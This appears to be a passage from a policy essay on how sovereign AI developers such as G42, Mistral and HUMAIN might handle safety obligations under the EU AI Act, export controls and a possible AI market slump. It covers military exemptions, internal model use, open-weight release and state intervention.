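The Gulf has shown interest in this market. The Middle East Institute writes that the region's leaders see AI as a "force multiplier" in fields including defence and intelligence. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes how the Emirates are bringing AI into defence through EDGE, a state-owned arms group. Bego warns that the boundary between civilian and military AI is becoming porous, so more AI could fall outside the Act, and that defence needs may add to the pressure on companies to lower their safety standards.

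A model built only for an army would fall entirely outside the Act. The Seoul commitments make no such exception for a signatory's frontier models, but any sensitive details would go mainly to the developer's home government, which might be the customer.

Internal use may be an even larger gap. Leicht argues that a new laboratory would depend on American coding agents until it had its own, and that a permanent follower could not keep up without them. A sovereign developer would therefore want to use its first strong model immediately to help build the next one, perhaps months before offering it to anyone.

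G42's framework does not deal with this kind of use, and lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers it. The Code does cover it, so Mistral has at least promised to assess it. Neither G42 nor HUMAIN has published a commitment that clearly addresses this danger, although a security failure could expose their models to theft from the first day.

### Open release without stronger rivals

Mistral sells open weights as protection against foreign governments. The American directive that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that pitch much more persuasive. A slump could further increase demand for open models, since Bego expects buyers to switch to them from more expensive frontier models.

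Open release would then be most profitable when it was also most dangerous. A leading developer could no longer argue that attackers already had better models. It might keep its best model closed because of its value, and G42 could do that without changing its business much. Doing the same would require Mistral to break a promise its customers rely on, although it could still give trusted customers the weights under contract.

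The American laboratories also do much of the work that other developers' safety rules depend on. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and G42 compares its models with ones that other organisations have cleared. If the best-resourced companies cut their testing, the state of the art would advance more slowly and G42 would have fewer cleared models for comparison.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that a crash would damage the reputation of AI safety and drive away funders. Non-profits such as METR and SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, could then find it harder to raise money. It also predicts more time to prepare for dangerous AI, but only on the assumption that today's methods will not produce it. If high costs caused the crash, those methods might still work.

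American practice is an unreliable standard even now. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then promised within days to host outside evaluators. Bego expects a slump to make it easier for governments to hire AI specialists, which could improve public supervision in that respect. The AI Office could recruit people who had previously chosen much higher pay in California.

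### What would hold a sovereign developer back

**The European market** would restrain Mistral most, and Mistral probably signed the Code partly because of it, despite misgivings about the AI Act. None of the Gulf developers has signed. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the Emirates have committed $35–59 billion to data centres in France, which gives Abu Dhabi a reason to stay on good terms with Europe. But the AI Office could not simply treat those data centres as G42's property to collect a fine.

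**American chip conditions** have the best record of changing a developer's behaviour, because G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to get chips. Al Mubarak calls computing power the biggest constraint on AI and says Abu Dhabi is "betting on the US technology stack", so the US still has leverage. Leicht expects Washington to reconsider exports once a foreign frontier project starts to succeed, so the controls would tighten as the developer's frontier share grew.

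That pressure would protect the American lead, and any safety benefit would be incidental. American officials might stop supplying a careful laboratory because it was ahead and keep supplying a reckless one that was behind. G42's partnership with MBZUAI shows that the conditions barely concern the models themselves. Their K2 Think model is based on a Chinese open model, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to that.

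The United States also has less one-sided leverage over Europe. The Dutch company ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, makes machines that are essential for manufacturing advanced chips. Leicht suggests that a European project could threaten to restrict their supply if the United States withheld chips. This would be very risky, but the possibility makes American export controls a weaker check on Mistral than on G42.

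Duties that become stricter with size are the most dependable restraint, because a serious attempt to build a frontier model would trigger them automatically. Their weakness is that the Commission could raise the compute threshold just before a European developer crossed it.

Slower spending would give developers more time for tests and make it easier to pause. It would also weaken the argument that pausing only lets a worse developer take the lead, at least if the closest rivals had slowed down too. But developers have not done much safety work just because they had time. G42's framework, for example, appears unchanged.

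**A state's fear of disaster** can make it act quickly against a developer. In June the American government acted against Anthropic, a leading American company, over what Leicht describes as domestic cybersecurity concerns, and access to its models stopped for nearly three weeks. No pledge or company framework covered here has had such a quick effect. But the government did not own Anthropic, and Leicht argues that it hardly considered the harm to allies who relied on the models. A state that owned the developer would find it harder to act, and would think first of its own citizens. Abu Dhabi would have strong reason to stop a model that threatened the Emirates' power grid, but much less reason to hold back one whose downloaded copies might be used against hospitals abroad.
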